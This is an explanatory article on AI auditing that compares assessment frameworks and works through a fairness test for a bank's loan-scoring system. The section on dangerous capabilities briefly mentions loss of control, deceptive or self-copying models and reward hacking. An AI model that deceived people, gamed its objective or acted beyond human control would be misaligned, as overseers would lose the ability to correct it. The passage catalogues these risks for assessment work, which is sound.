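# Dimensions and criteria for auditing AI systems, and how assessment taxonomies overlap

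## What an AI audit checks and the terms it uses

In an AI audit, an auditor examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reports a finding. The practice borrows from financial auditing, in which an outsider inspects a company's books and gives an opinion on them. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) traces AI auditing as a research field to a 2014 article on auditing algorithms. Some lawmakers now require such audits. New York City, for example, requires an independent audit when companies use AI to inform employment decisions. Most frameworks group what an auditor should examine under a few headings, such as fairness, robustness or transparency, which are the dimensions of the audit.

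Suppose a bank buys a system that reads a loan application, estimates the chance that the applicant will fail to repay, and turns the estimate into a score. Loan officers approve applicants with high scores, refuse those with low scores, and look more closely at those in between. A software company trained the model on past loans, and the bank connected the model to its own forms and chose the cut-offs.

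### Who audits, what they examine and what comes out

The software company can examine its own product, which Bogen (2025) calls a first-party audit in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology. If the bank examines the product it is buying, or pays a specialist firm to do so, the audit is second-party, because a contract links the auditor to the company under review. A third-party auditor has no such link, or a much weaker one. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses only two classes, internal and external. Its external auditors include audit firms, researchers, civil-society groups and the EU's notified bodies (organisations that member states authorise to check products). Bogen would count many of the hired firms as second-party.

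The public tends to trust an audit more when the auditor is more independent of the company, but more independent auditors usually see less of the system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes three typical levels of access. A developer's own team has white-box access, so it can inspect the training data and the inside of the model. A trusted outside firm has grey-box access, which lets it read documentation and run tests under controlled conditions. Independent researchers and ordinary users have black-box access and can only submit inputs and read outputs. A researcher with black-box access to the loan system could submit invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores. This test is useful but limited because, as Bogen points out, a system can pass statistical tests for bias on its outputs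 and still rely on unacceptable stereotypes to produce them.

Readers can infer little about an audit's independence from the word "external" alone. Bogen compares two hiring-software companies, HireVue and pymetrics, that both brought in outsiders to check their claims about bias. HireVue made readers accept a legal agreement before seeing the report, which did not disclose how much the company had influenced its wording. The academics who examined pymetrics published their contract, protocol and budget. They took payment as a research grant before delivering results, and the contract barred the company from editing the findings. Other scholars still criticised the arrangement as a conflict of interest.

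Mökander and colleagues distinguish three types of audit by what auditors examine. A governance audit examines how the software company develops and tests its products and who is responsible for what. A model audit examines the trained model before release. An application audit examines a product built on the model, in this case the scoring system as the bank runs it. Their scheme concerns large language models, but it fits the loan case well enough.

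*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, is one of the most detailed assessment catalogues in the field. It distinguishes more finely between the model, the AI component (the model plus the steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs) and the AI application, which adds the surrounding software and the context of use. For example, if the bank's form records a missing income as zero, the application will refuse the wrong people even if the model is sound.

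*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of testing one part and drawing conclusions about the whole. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues want auditors of the companies that build the most capable AI systems to cover hardware, internal use and decision-making as well as models. Auditing only finished applications is also inadequate. Mökander and colleagues argue that some problems, such as where the training data came from, are best addressed earlier in the supply chain.

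An audit produces a report. Brundage and colleagues recommend that it state the scope, how much confidence the audit can support, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, the conditions under which those conclusions hold, and recommendations for fixing problems. They emphasize the conditions because AI systems change, and a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Some regimes also prescribe the form of the verdict. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms, the auditor must choose between "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative", and either of the last two must come with suggested improvements and a deadline. Other audits lead to a certificate.

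### Evaluation, red-teaming, impact assessment and assurance

Bogen finds that people often use "audit" interchangeably with four other terms. As a result, a company can do one of these things and let the public believe it has done another.

*Evaluation* is the broadest of these terms. Brundage and colleagues use it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation operating it. Measuring how often the loan score is wrong is an evaluation, which anyone with the data can do without a standard to pass or fail. They reserve *verification* for confirming a specific claim, such as the software company's statement that the model ignores postcodes. An audit normally contains evaluations and verifications, and adds a systematic procedure, a qualified examiner and a conclusion that others can rely on.

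*Red-teaming* is a technique in which testers deliberately attack a system to draw out harmful outputs or expose weaknesses. Bogen notes that it can serve two quite different aims. A team looking for unforeseen harms needs many kinds of people who are free to explore, while a team testing a particular safeguard may do better with specialists and a fixed protocol. An auditor can use the results of either as evidence, but a company's statement that it "did red-teaming" doesn't show how broad the search was or how independent the testers were.

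An *impact assessment* describes what a system could do to the people it affects, and the organisation that builds or uses the system often writes it. In 2024, Colorado's legislature passed an act against algorithmic discrimination that required companies deploying AI systems to write impact assessments covering the systems' intended uses, their potential risks, and the companies' methods for measuring and reducing bias. An auditor might later check the quality of the bank's impact assessment.

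The meaning of *assurance* is contested. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) takes the term from business accounting and treats an audit as one part of assurance. It defines an audit as an examination of a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, to find what is wrong. Assurance also examines the process that produced those outcomes, continues throughout the system's life, and aims to improve the system. Mökander and colleagues acknowledge this narrow sense of "audit" but use a broader one that includes an organisation's development process and quality management. Brundage and colleagues use "assurance" to mean the justified confidence in a claim that an audit provides.

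Much of this disagreement is about labels, since both sides want someone to examine process as well as outcomes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that earlier writers counted process reviews as audits, and they explain their own choice partly by the word's punitive associations. The broad sense of "audit" is more useful for comparing frameworks because many of them mix questions about a system with questions about the people running it.

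### The dimensions in plain words

Frameworks list different dimensions and group them differently, but about ten ideas recur. Many of the definitions below come from *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary risk-management framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published and is now revising.

*Reliability* means that a system works correctly under expected conditions for as long as it is in use. *Robustness* means that it keeps working when conditions vary, including in ways nobody planned for. NIST focuses on broad changes of setting, whereas Poretschkin and colleagues focus on small disturbances in the input, such as noise in an image. Their catalogue treats robustness as part of reliability.

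*Safety* means that the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. *Security* means protection against people who want to break in, steal, tamper or disrupt. Sources draw the boundary between them differently. Brundage and colleagues count harm that a user causes deliberately as a safety matter, while NIST discusses misuse of a model under security and resilience.

*Fairness* means that the system does not unjustifiably disadvantage individuals or groups. A system can be unfair even if its predictions are roughly balanced across demographic groups. NIST gives the example of one that people with disabilities cannot use.

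*Transparency* is how much people can find out about a system and its outputs, and *explainability* is how much they can find out about how it arrives at those outputs. NIST uses transparency for what happened and explainability for how it happened. It adds a third term, interpretability, for why the system reached a decision and what that decision means to the user. Poretschkin and colleagues use "transparency" as the umbrella term for the whole group.

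*Human oversight* means that people watch the system, understand what it is doing and can step in. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from human agency, the wider idea that people should stay in control of the important parts of their lives. Oversight is one way to protect agency. For example, a loan officer who reviews each score exercises oversight, and an applicant who can question a refusal has some agency.

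*Privacy* means protecting personal information and people's control over it. AI makes this harder because a system may infer private facts that nobody gave it. *Accountability* means that it is clear who answers for the system's decisions, and that someone has the means to act when those decisions do harm. According to NIST, accountability presupposes transparency, because nobody can answer for a decision without knowing how it was made.

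### From a dimension down to the evidence

Fairness is too broad for an auditor to test directly, so frameworks break it down in levels until it is specific enough to judge. Poretschkin and colleagues divide each dimension into risk areas, which are groups of related risks that similar measures can reduce, and set criteria within each area. The level below the criteria consists of the measures and test results that show whether the system meets them.

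For the loan system, one such path starts at fairness and leads to the risk that the model has learned from past lending to discriminate. A criterion might then require every group's approval rate to be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate, a ratio US employers know from tests of hiring decisions. The evidence would be last year's approvals and refusals, counted by group.

An audit's finding can depend on the criterion it uses. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would offend again. Journalists at ProPublica compared false positives, meaning people the tool wrongly marked as likely reoffenders, and found a disparity against Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated across groups, meaning that the same score corresponded to the same rate of reoffending in each group. A later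 auditing program confirmed both claims. Both claims concerned fairness and drew on the same underlying data, so naming the dimension did not settle the dispute.

People who agree on a criterion can still disagree about the evidence. Bogen describes a fair-lending review of the company Upstart, where the question was whether there was an equally accurate lending model with less disparate impact. The company and its monitor could not agree on how to account for statistical uncertainty in the measurements.

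Frameworks use dimensions partly to set the scope of an audit. Poretschkin and colleagues have the assessor begin by rating, for each dimension, how much damage a failure could do in the system's particular use. A low rating takes the dimension out of the audit. An assessor can leave out fairness for an industrial system that processes no personal data and barely affects its users, but hardly for a system that decides who gets a loan. Reliability can never receive a low rating in their scheme, because if errors did not matter, a random number generator could replace the system.

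Dimensions are also a way to divide the work among specialists. A statistician who compares error rates between groups is rarely the right person to attack the bank's servers or read its data-protection paperwork. Brundage and colleagues expect many auditing organisations to lack the full range of expertise, and suggest subcontracting or forming consortia.

In the audit report, a bank's board can absorb half a dozen headed summaries more easily than several hundred separate test results, and the headings allow some comparison between systems. But NIST warns that handling the characteristics one at a time will not make a system trustworthy. Bogen adds that assessors should record relevant harms outside the scope they set, since assessors using a fixed list can overlook what it omits.

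### Five checks on the loan system

An auditor of the bank's system might start with these questions:

1. How often does the score wrongly predict that someone will default, for applicants as a whole and for each age group?
2. Does the score jump when an applicant rounds an income figure or misspells a job title?
3. Does a refused applicant receive reasons that he or she can understand and challenge?
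4. Do loan officers have the authority, the time and the information to overrule a score?
5. Could an outsider recover past borrowers' personal details from the model?

The question about wrong predictions can fall under two headings. Suppose the score is wrong for 8 per cent of all applicants but for 20 per cent of those under 25, because the training data contained few young borrowers. NIST covers accuracy, including separate results for different segments of the data, under validity and reliability. Poretschkin and colleagues describe the same fault, poorer quality for an under-represented group, under fairness. An auditor who records the result under both headings may count one defect twice in the overall grade, while recording it under only one makes the other look better than it should.

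## The dimensions used by the main frameworks

NIST and the Fraunhofer catalogue put the misjudged young borrowers under different headings because they work from different lists. Researchers at MIT and partner institutions keep a public database of such lists, the MIT AI Risk Repository. The repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* gives the current count as 74 frameworks and classifications, from which the researchers have extracted more than 1,700 risks. According to the repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version, in August 2024, covered 43 frameworks, and three later versions added 13, 9 and 9.

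The figure covers only the lists the researchers found and chose to include, so the true number is probably higher. But an auditor could not use some of the entries as checklists. The nine newest, for example, include a British government discussion paper on the most capable AI models and a research agenda of 18 unsolved problems with language models. The six lists below are all meant for assessing AI systems and are enough to show how differently people divide the same subject.

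### The EU expert group and the lists that descend from it

In June 2018 the European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group put out a draft of its ethics guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text in April 2019. As Gasparotti and Hoffmann, in *Ethics guidelines for “trustworthy AI”*, describe the reasoning, the group began with fundamental rights, drew four ethical principles from them, and turned those principles into requirements. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists seven:

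1. Human agency and oversight, so that people stay able to decide for themselves
2. Technical robustness and safety
3. Privacy and data governance, including control over who can see the data
4. Transparency, including telling people when they are dealing with an AI system
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. Societal and environmental well-being, for future generations too
7. Accountability

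The guidelines came with a trial checklist, which organisations tested in the second half of 2019. The High-Level Expert Group on AI collected fifty in-depth interviews and the answers to two questionnaires before it published the final version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, in July 2020. ALTAI divides each requirement into topics and lists questions under each topic. One question under human oversight is whether there is a "stop button". An organisation fills in the list about its own system and may add or leave out questions to suit its sector. The group's members expressly decline to guarantee that a system assessed this way meets the seven requirements.

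Some of the seven are much broader than others. Technical robustness and safety covers security, general safety, fall-back plans, accuracy, and reliability. A bank that reports "a weakness in technical robustness" could mean that hackers can get into its system or that its loan scores are often wrong. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness covers unfair bias, access for people with disabilities, and the involvement of people the system affects.

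EU legislators later wrote their own list into law. Articles 9 to 15 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the AI Act, contain the requirements for high-risk AI systems. The articles deal in turn with:

- a risk management system (Article 9)
- data and data governance (Article 10)
- technical documentation (Article 11)
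- record-keeping (Article 12)
- transparency and information for deployers, meaning the organisations that use the system (Article 13)
- human oversight (Article 14)
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15)

The bank's loan system would fall under these articles because the Act lists creditworthiness assessment as a high-risk use (Dhiman, 2026, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*).

Fairness has no article of its own in this part of the Act. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) places the general duty to deal with bias in Article 10, on data, and an affected person's right to an explanation in Article 86. An auditor who checked only Articles 9 to 15 would examine what the software company tells the bank, but could miss the bank's duty to explain its decision to a refused applicant.

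The Fraunhofer catalogue has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Poretschkin and colleagues adapted them from the expert group's seven requirements, by way of a 2019 white paper by computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers. They published the German catalogue in 2021 and the English translation in 2023. The adaptation splits the expert group's broad technical requirement into reliability, which mainly concerns the AI component, and safety and security, which mainly concerns the software around it.

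Accountability and societal and environmental well-being disappear as headings. Poretschkin and colleagues don't give a separate reason for dropping each one, but their general rule explains much of the change. They cover risks that come from machine learning or that it makes considerably worse, and they leave ordinary code quality and hardware security to existing standards. They also add a risk area that the expert group's headings lack, "control of dynamics", which covers changes after the assessment and appears in five of the six dimensions. Under fairness, for example, the bank would have to consider what happens when interest rates rise and a different mix of people starts applying for loans.

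MISSION KI, a German federal initiative, published a voluntary quality standard in November 2025 for AI systems that fall below the AI Act's high-risk threshold. It is meant mainly for start-ups and other small and medium-sized companies. The initiative's entry in an international catalogue of assessment tools, the OECD's *MISSION KI*, gives six dimensions:

- data quality, protection and governance
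- non-discrimination
- transparency
- human oversight and control
- reliability
- AI-specific cybersecurity

The standard builds on the expert group's guidelines and takes its test criteria from three German sources, including the Fraunhofer catalogue. Like that catalogue, it has no heading for accountability or the environment. It puts general safety under reliability and gives cybersecurity its own dimension.

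The same OECD entry describes the expert group's principles as a foundation for the AI Act's requirements as well, so four of the six lists are related. All four include transparency and human oversight, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the later lists took much of their content from the earliest one.

### NIST's base and its vertical box

NIST sorts its guidance under seven headings, which it calls characteristics:

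- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed
- accountable and transparent

The NIST framework takes several definitions, including those of reliability, accuracy and robustness, from international standards. It and the expert group each list seven dimensions, but the lists differ. NIST has no heading for effects on society or for human oversight, which it mentions only briefly under validity and safety.

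NIST is unusual in showing how its characteristics relate to each other. In its diagram, "valid and reliable" is the base for five other characteristics. "Accountable and transparent" is a vertical box beside them because it relates to all the others.

NIST puts validity and reliability at the base because it considers them necessary for trustworthiness. If the bank's score does not predict who will repay, keeping it secure and explaining it does little good. They aren't sufficient, though, and NIST also considers accurate but opaque systems undesirable. Similarly, MISSION KI's rules, like Fraunhofer's, require every assessment to cover reliability.

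The vertical box concerns what people can find out about a system. A transparent system may still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair, as NIST acknowledges, but it is hard to tell whether an opaque one has these faults. A lack of transparency therefore weakens an audit's other findings. If the software company won't disclose how it chose the loans in its training data, the auditor has less reason to trust a good result on fairness.

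NIST leaves metrics and thresholds to human judgement rather than turning this diagram into a scoring rule, and adds that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". As well as listing characteristics, the framework groups the work an organisation does into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), as Dhiman sets out. A companion document of July 2024 divides the risks of generative AI into twelve areas, including privacy, environmental impacts and intellectual property.

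### The ten Eticas categories

Galdon Clavell and her co-authors work at Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, and their July 2026 taxonomy has ten top-level categories:

- reliability
- security and misuse
- privacy and confidentiality
- bias and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- governance
- environmental impact
- agentic AI
- organisational readiness
- autonomy and agency

Galdon Clavell and colleagues derived these from audits of more than fifty systems in twelve sectors, and they call the result "a residue of practice". At the lowest of the three levels, they split a risk if assessing it would take two different methods, and merge two risks if auditors would always test them together. The current version has 70 risks at this level.

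This rule produces distinctions that the value-based lists lack. Under reliability, for example, the taxonomy separates whether a system performs correctly from whether it fails safely, because auditors assess the two with different methods. The rule also ties the categories to the work Eticas has happened to do, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues expect the boundaries between categories to change as others apply the taxonomy.

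Agentic AI, the most distinctive category, covers systems that plan, use other software and carry out chains of actions with little human involvement. An agent with permission to delete files might interpret an instruction too broadly, or several agents with conflicting goals might together do something that none of them was set up to do. Galdon Clavell and colleagues find only weak matches for this category in the AI Act and NIST's framework. They attribute this to timing, because the binding rules were complete before such systems appeared or just as they did. An auditor using the older lists would have to split the same questions among reliability, security and human oversight.

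Eticas publishes eight of the ten categories and 32 of the 70 risks. It has not published "autonomy and agency" and "organisational readiness", which it describes as still emerging. Loss of meaningful human control falls under autonomy and agency. Outsiders therefore cannot yet inspect in detail how the taxonomy covers this topic, although the expert group placed it first and it has its own article in the AI Act.

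### Where each topic goes

The table shows the heading that covers each topic in the six lists. "None" means that the list has no clear place for it.

| Topic | EU expert group | NIST | AI Act, Articles 9–15 | Fraunhofer | MISSION KI | Eticas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, reliability, robustness | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable | Article 15 | Reliability | Reliability | Reliability |
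| Safety | Technical robustness and safety | Safe | No separate heading; risk management (Article 9) | Safety and security | Reliability | No separate heading; partly reliability |
| Security | Technical robustness and safety | Secure and resilient | Article 15 | Safety and security; some attacks under reliability | AI-specific cybersecurity | Security and misuse |
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | No separate heading; data governance (Article 10) | Fairness | Non-discrimination | Bias and fairness |
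| Transparency and explanation | Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Article 13 | Transparency | Transparency | Transparency and explainability |
| Human oversight | Human agency and oversight | No separate heading; mentioned under validity and safety | Article 14 | Autonomy and control | Human oversight and control | Autonomy and agency (emerging) |
| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | No separate heading; partly Article 10 | Data protection | Data quality, protection and governance | Privacy and confidentiality |
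| Data quality | Privacy and data governance | No separate heading | Article 10 | No separate heading; measures under each dimension | Data quality, protection and governance | No separate heading; a cause of other risks |
| Accountability | Accountability | Accountable and transparent | No separate heading; partly Articles 9, 11 and 12 | No separate heading; auditability under transparency | No separate heading; documentation under transparency | Governance |
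| Environment | Societal and environmental well-being | No separate heading; environmental danger under safe | None | None | None | Environmental impact |
| Work, society and democracy | Societal and environmental well-being | None | None | None | None | No separate heading; deskilling under autonomy and agency (emerging) |

Nearly every list has a clear place for accuracy, security and transparency. The bottom three rows are much less even.

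**Accountability.** The expert group's self-assessment list divides this requirement into auditability and risk management, and adds that people who suffer an unjust effect should be able to obtain redress. Later lists keep only some of these parts. Poretschkin and colleagues put auditability under transparency, where it means that the developer has documented and verified how the system was built and runs. The AI Act's articles cover risk management, technical documentation and automatic logs. Eticas brings the parts together again under governance, with one group for responsibilities, decision rights and redress, and another for records.

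The difference would matter at the bank if it kept excellent logs but had never decided who may reverse a wrong refusal. An auditor using the Fraunhofer headings would find good auditability, and would have to look under autonomy and control for anything about the applicant's position. An auditor using the Eticas headings would record a governance failure. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call governance the main failure mode in real incidents, but they base this on their experience and give no counts, so it is best read as practitioners' judgement.

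**Environmental and social effects.** Only the expert group puts both under one heading. Its list includes questions about energy use and carbon emissions, whether the employer consulted workers in advance, the loss of skills, and harm to democracy. Eticas has a category for the environment but none for society at large. NIST's definition of safety mentions danger to the environment, which would cover a chemical spill more naturally than a data centre's electricity use. Article 1 of the AI Act, as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, includes environmental protection among the Act's general aims, but Articles 9 to 15 contain no matching requirement.

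In Galdon Clavell and colleagues' comparison with 18 outside frameworks, environmental impact has a match in four, and in none of the seven they class as compliance frameworks. This gives only modest support to their claim that there is now broad consensus on environmental concerns. Security and misuse has a close match in eleven. One likely reason for the gap is that these effects are hard to attribute to a single system. The bank can measure the electricity its loan model uses, but its auditor could hardly establish how the model has affected employment in banking.

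**Security.** All six lists cover security, but they can classify the same attack differently. NIST lists adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, as a security concern. So does the AI Act. The text of Article 15 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya names them alongside data poisoning (an attacker's manipulation of the training data). Eticas also counts them as attacks. Poretschkin and colleagues put them under reliability, together with accidental disturbances such as noise, because in both cases the AI component should have handled the input correctly.

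Frameworks also differ in how they classify attacks that extract personal data. If an outsider can recover past borrowers' details from the loan model, Eticas files the problem under privacy, and Fraunhofer places the risk of re-identification under data protection. Article 15 of the AI Act includes confidentiality attacks under cybersecurity. A bank could therefore receive a clean security report under one framework and a poor one under another, even if the tests and results were identical.

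### What the lists divide by

Most of these headings divide the subject by value, technical property, harm or organisational process. The bank's shortage of data on young borrowers could fit any of the four. In a list of values, it comes under fairness. In a list of technical properties, it is low accuracy on one segment of the data. In a list of harms, it is a group of people not getting loans they would have repaid. In a list of processes, it is a missing check when the software company assembled its training data.

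The expert group's list is the clearest example of dividing by value, since the group derived it from rights and ethical principles. People who disagree about technology can often agree on such a list, and it can include concerns that nobody has learned to measure, such as harm to democracy. But such lists are vague. Gasparotti and Hoffmann, reviewing the guidelines, wanted more concrete examples, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues consider the OECD's five AI principles too coarse for planning an audit.

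Much of NIST's list consists of technical properties, as does Article 15 of the AI Act. These are easier to test, although the Act asks only for an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and does not define how to assess it. Testing these properties helps least when a system works exactly as intended and the problem is the use itself. A very accurate loan score could still leave loan officers unable to judge an application without it. Measuring the model's accuracy would not reveal this deskilling, but the expert group has a question about it.

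Eticas divides mainly by harm, as does the MIT repository, which sorts its risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Naming a harm suggests what to test, but a list of harms reflects what its compilers have already met or read about. When Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared their categories with NIST's twelve generative AI risks, they found that they covered seven directly, four partially, and one, intellectual property, not at all. They reported that gap rather than claim a weak match, and they argue that a system audit cannot settle questions of copyright or patents.

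Galdon Clavell and colleagues found that the MIT database lists a cause (lack of diversity in development teams), a mechanism (dataset bias) and a harm (discriminatory outcomes) at the same level. An auditor who treated these as separate risks might investigate one chain of events three times. They consider this overlap acceptable in a research database that aims to be comprehensive, but not in an audit plan.

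ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI, is the clearest example of division by organisational process. Dhiman counts 38 controls in it, under nine objectives. According to Galdon Clavell and colleagues, their subjects include policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, data, and information for interested parties. These controls cover causes of problems that no test of a model can identify, such as having no one responsible for checking fairness before release. But they leave the model's behaviour largely unexamined, so the software company could have a sound procedure for impact assessments and still sell a biased score.

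Two of the frameworks that Galdon Clavell and colleagues compare are organized in other ways. IBM's AI Risk Atlas mostly groups risks by the stages data passes through, such as input and output, which suits developers because it matches the order of their work. TC260, a Chinese framework, groups risks by where they originate.

Few lists use a single principle of classification. The AI Act's seven articles include processes (risk management), documents, a component of the system (data) and technical properties. The Eticas list is mostly about harms, but "governance" is a process and "agentic AI" is a type of system. Mixing principles is practical because each covers something that another leaves out, but it also makes one fault more likely to fit two headings.

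Galdon Clavell and colleagues conclude that audit, research, policy and development need different lists, and that the field should not be expected to settle on one. This is in slight tension with their complaint that regulators cannot compare audits because every provider uses its own taxonomy. They propose keeping several lists and linking them through shared identifiers. Relying on a single list can mean missing risks. MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, reported in 2024 that even the most thorough framework in the repository's first version missed about 30 per cent of the risks found across all the frameworks. Some of those omissions were presumably deliberate, as when a framework for one industry leaves out the risks of another.

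### Lists of dangerous capabilities

Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models also publish safety frameworks, but these focus on mass harm that a model could cause or help someone cause. Typical headings are cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control, which means an AI system acting against human intentions in ways that people cannot stop. For each heading, the developer describes a dangerous level of capability, tests whether the model has reached it, and requires stronger safeguards if it has.

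The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published in 2025, is a broader example. The MIT AI Risk Repository summarises it as having six stages, from identifying risks and setting thresholds to mitigation and governance. The framework recognises four types of risk: misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risk. An ordinary audit could also cover accidents, so the two kinds of framework overlap somewhat.

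The main difference is in what counts as a good result. The lists for ordinary audits treat more reliability as better, but under a heading such as biological weapons, a model that gives reliable instructions is more dangerous than one that makes mistakes. A chatbot could therefore be accurate, private, robust and equally helpful to every group of users, and one of its most serious risks would be how well it helps a user who wants to make a weapon. The lists for ordinary audits cover this risk only marginally. Eticas has a sub-group for harmful misuse, for example, and the expert group asks developers whether they have assessed malicious use.

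A capability list has the opposite gap. The bank's loan model cannot write malicious software or design a pathogen, so it would pass no matter how many young borrowers it wrongly refused. Nothing on the list would lead an assessor to compare error rates between age groups or ask whether applicants receive an explanation.

The MIT AI Risk Repository covers both kinds of risk and divides them further. It puts the use of AI for cyberattacks or weapons under malicious actors. Its AI system safety category includes models with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or the ability to spread copies of themselves, and models that pursue their own goals. They may do so through reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

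The High-Level Expert Group on AI also includes that last fault in its 2020 list. Under reliability, it asks developers of systems that keep learning whether they have considered the system "learning novel or unusual methods to score well on its objective function". An auditor using that list would record the answer alongside those on fall-back plans and reproducibility, while a frontier developer might treat the same behaviour as an early sign of loss of control.

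## How a dimension is broken down into testable criteria

A bank that wants its loan system to be fair has to decide which groups to compare, what to measure and how large a difference to accept. Frameworks organise those decisions differently. An assessor using the Fraunhofer catalogue starts from the damage the system could do in its particular use. An assessor using the German specification VDE SPEC 90012 answers fixed questions on a graded scale. Auditors at Eticas try to define each risk narrowly enough to test it with one protocol.

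### The Fraunhofer procedure

Poretschkin and colleagues ask first for a short profile of the system. It covers the system's task, its inputs and outputs, how far people supervise it, and the settings in which nobody should use it. The assessor then takes five steps for each dimension:

1. Rate the protection requirement, meaning how much damage a failure on this dimension could do, as low, medium or high.
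2. If the rating is medium or high, work out which risks in each risk area apply to this system.
3. Set objectives that describe when the remaining risk would be acceptable.
4. Turn the objectives into criteria, with a target interval (a range of acceptable values) for every metric.
5. Document the measures and test results that show whether the system meets the criteria.

The ratings follow IT-Grundschutz, a German government method for IT security. For fairness, the rating depends mainly on how the system affects the people it judges, and only slightly on damage to the company's reputation. The catalogue rates systems high if they control access to essential services, such as automated credit lending, visas and university admissions. Systems that suggest whom to tag in a photo are rated medium. Systems that predict machine failures or recommend personalised advertising are rated low, though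 an auditor could reasonably dispute the advertising rating if the advertisements were for jobs or flats.

Reliability can never get a low rating, because random outputs would then do just as well and because the other dimensions also need a system that works at least moderately well. A bank that decided each application by coin toss would approve every group at about the same rate and so do well on a test of equal approval rates, but its decisions would be useless.

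In the risk analysis, the assessor considers how much harm each kind of failure would do in the system's particular use. Poretschkin and colleagues compare two systems that read handwriting. Mistakes matter little in one that suggests how to complete a word, and much more in one that checks signatures on contracts. The catalogue lists typical risks for each area, but the assessor has to look for others too.

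The catalogue sets no universal thresholds because it is meant for every kind of machine-learning system. A minimum accuracy that suited the word-completion system would be far too low for the signature checker, and one that suited the signature checker would rule out useful word-completion products. Assessors therefore choose the metric and target interval themselves and must justify both for the system in question. They can use a qualitative criterion where no number fits the objective.

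The fifth step covers four places where a developer can reduce a risk: the data, the AI component, the embedding (the software around the component) and the system's operation. Depending on the measure, the catalogue calls for an explanation, a test report, a description of a process, or a combination of these. Developers don't have to take every measure it suggests. The assessor judges whether the chosen measures are enough together, and records any criterion that the system doesn't meet or only partly meets.

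A system can receive a positive assessment before it goes into service. In that case, the assessor judges whether the planned processes, such as regular checks for new bias, would be adequate. If the system is already running, the assessor should also find out whether those processes exist and work.

### The loan system's fairness, step by step

The bank's system has a high protection requirement because the catalogue assigns that level to automated lending. The assessor looks for groups that the system might disadvantage, starting with the characteristics protected by Germany's General Equal Treatment Act: ethnic origin, gender, religion or ideology, disability, age and sexual identity. Suppose the assessor identifies applicants under 25 as one such group because the training data contained few young borrowers.

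Not every difference between groups is unfair. Poretschkin and colleagues think an insurer may have good reason to use a customer's age to set a premium, because age can be related to cost, but they consider price differences by gender in car insurance undesirable. The bank might similarly argue that its young borrowers default more often, so their approval rate will be lower. If the assessor accepts this after checking that the law allows it, the objective could be that young people who would repay a loan are no more likely to be refused than older people who would repay.

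The catalogue's appendix lists 19 definitions of fairness. This objective corresponds to *equal opportunity*, which requires the same rate of wrongful refusals in each group. A simple metric is the difference between the two rates, ignoring which is higher. With a target interval of zero to five percentage points, the criterion becomes:

*Among applicants who would repay, the share whom the system refuses differs by no more than five percentage points between those under 25 and everyone else.*

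To test this, the assessor could run the system on past borrowers whose repayment record the bank knows. The figures below are invented.

| | Under 25 | 25 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Past borrowers in the test | 1,250 | 4,500 |
| Borrowers who repaid | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Borrowers who repaid but whom the system would refuse | 180 (18% of those who repaid) | 400 (10% of those who repaid) |
| All borrowers whom the system would approve | 900 (72%) | 3,735 (83%) |

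The gap in wrongful refusals is eight points, so the system fails the criterion. But it would pass the 80 per cent rule for approval rates, because the ratio of those rates is 72 to 83, or about 87 per cent.

Sample size also matters. With these numbers, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 5.4 to 10.6 points, entirely above the limit. If the test had included only 100 young borrowers who repaid, with the same rates, the interval would run from about 0.4 to 15.6 points, and the assessor could not tell whether the system met the criterion. A complete criterion therefore needs a rule for dealing with uncertainty.

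The catalogue also calls for either a criterion on bias in the training data or a reason for not examining it. The assessor might require the share of under-25s in the data to be close to their share of applicants. The developer could then give young borrowers' records more weight in training and test the model on data it has not seen. At the bank, the assessor would check the cut-offs and what loan officers do with middling scores, because either could widen the gap. The bank would also need to recalculate the gap at fixed intervals, such as every three months.

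The arithmetic leaves no room for opinion once the test data and the metric are fixed, and the high protection requirement leaves very little. Most of the other choices were judgments:

- drawing the line at 25, and comparing age groups in the first place
- accepting a higher default rate as a reason for fewer approvals
- choosing equal opportunity over the other 18 definitions
- setting the limit at five points rather than three or ten
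- testing on past borrowers

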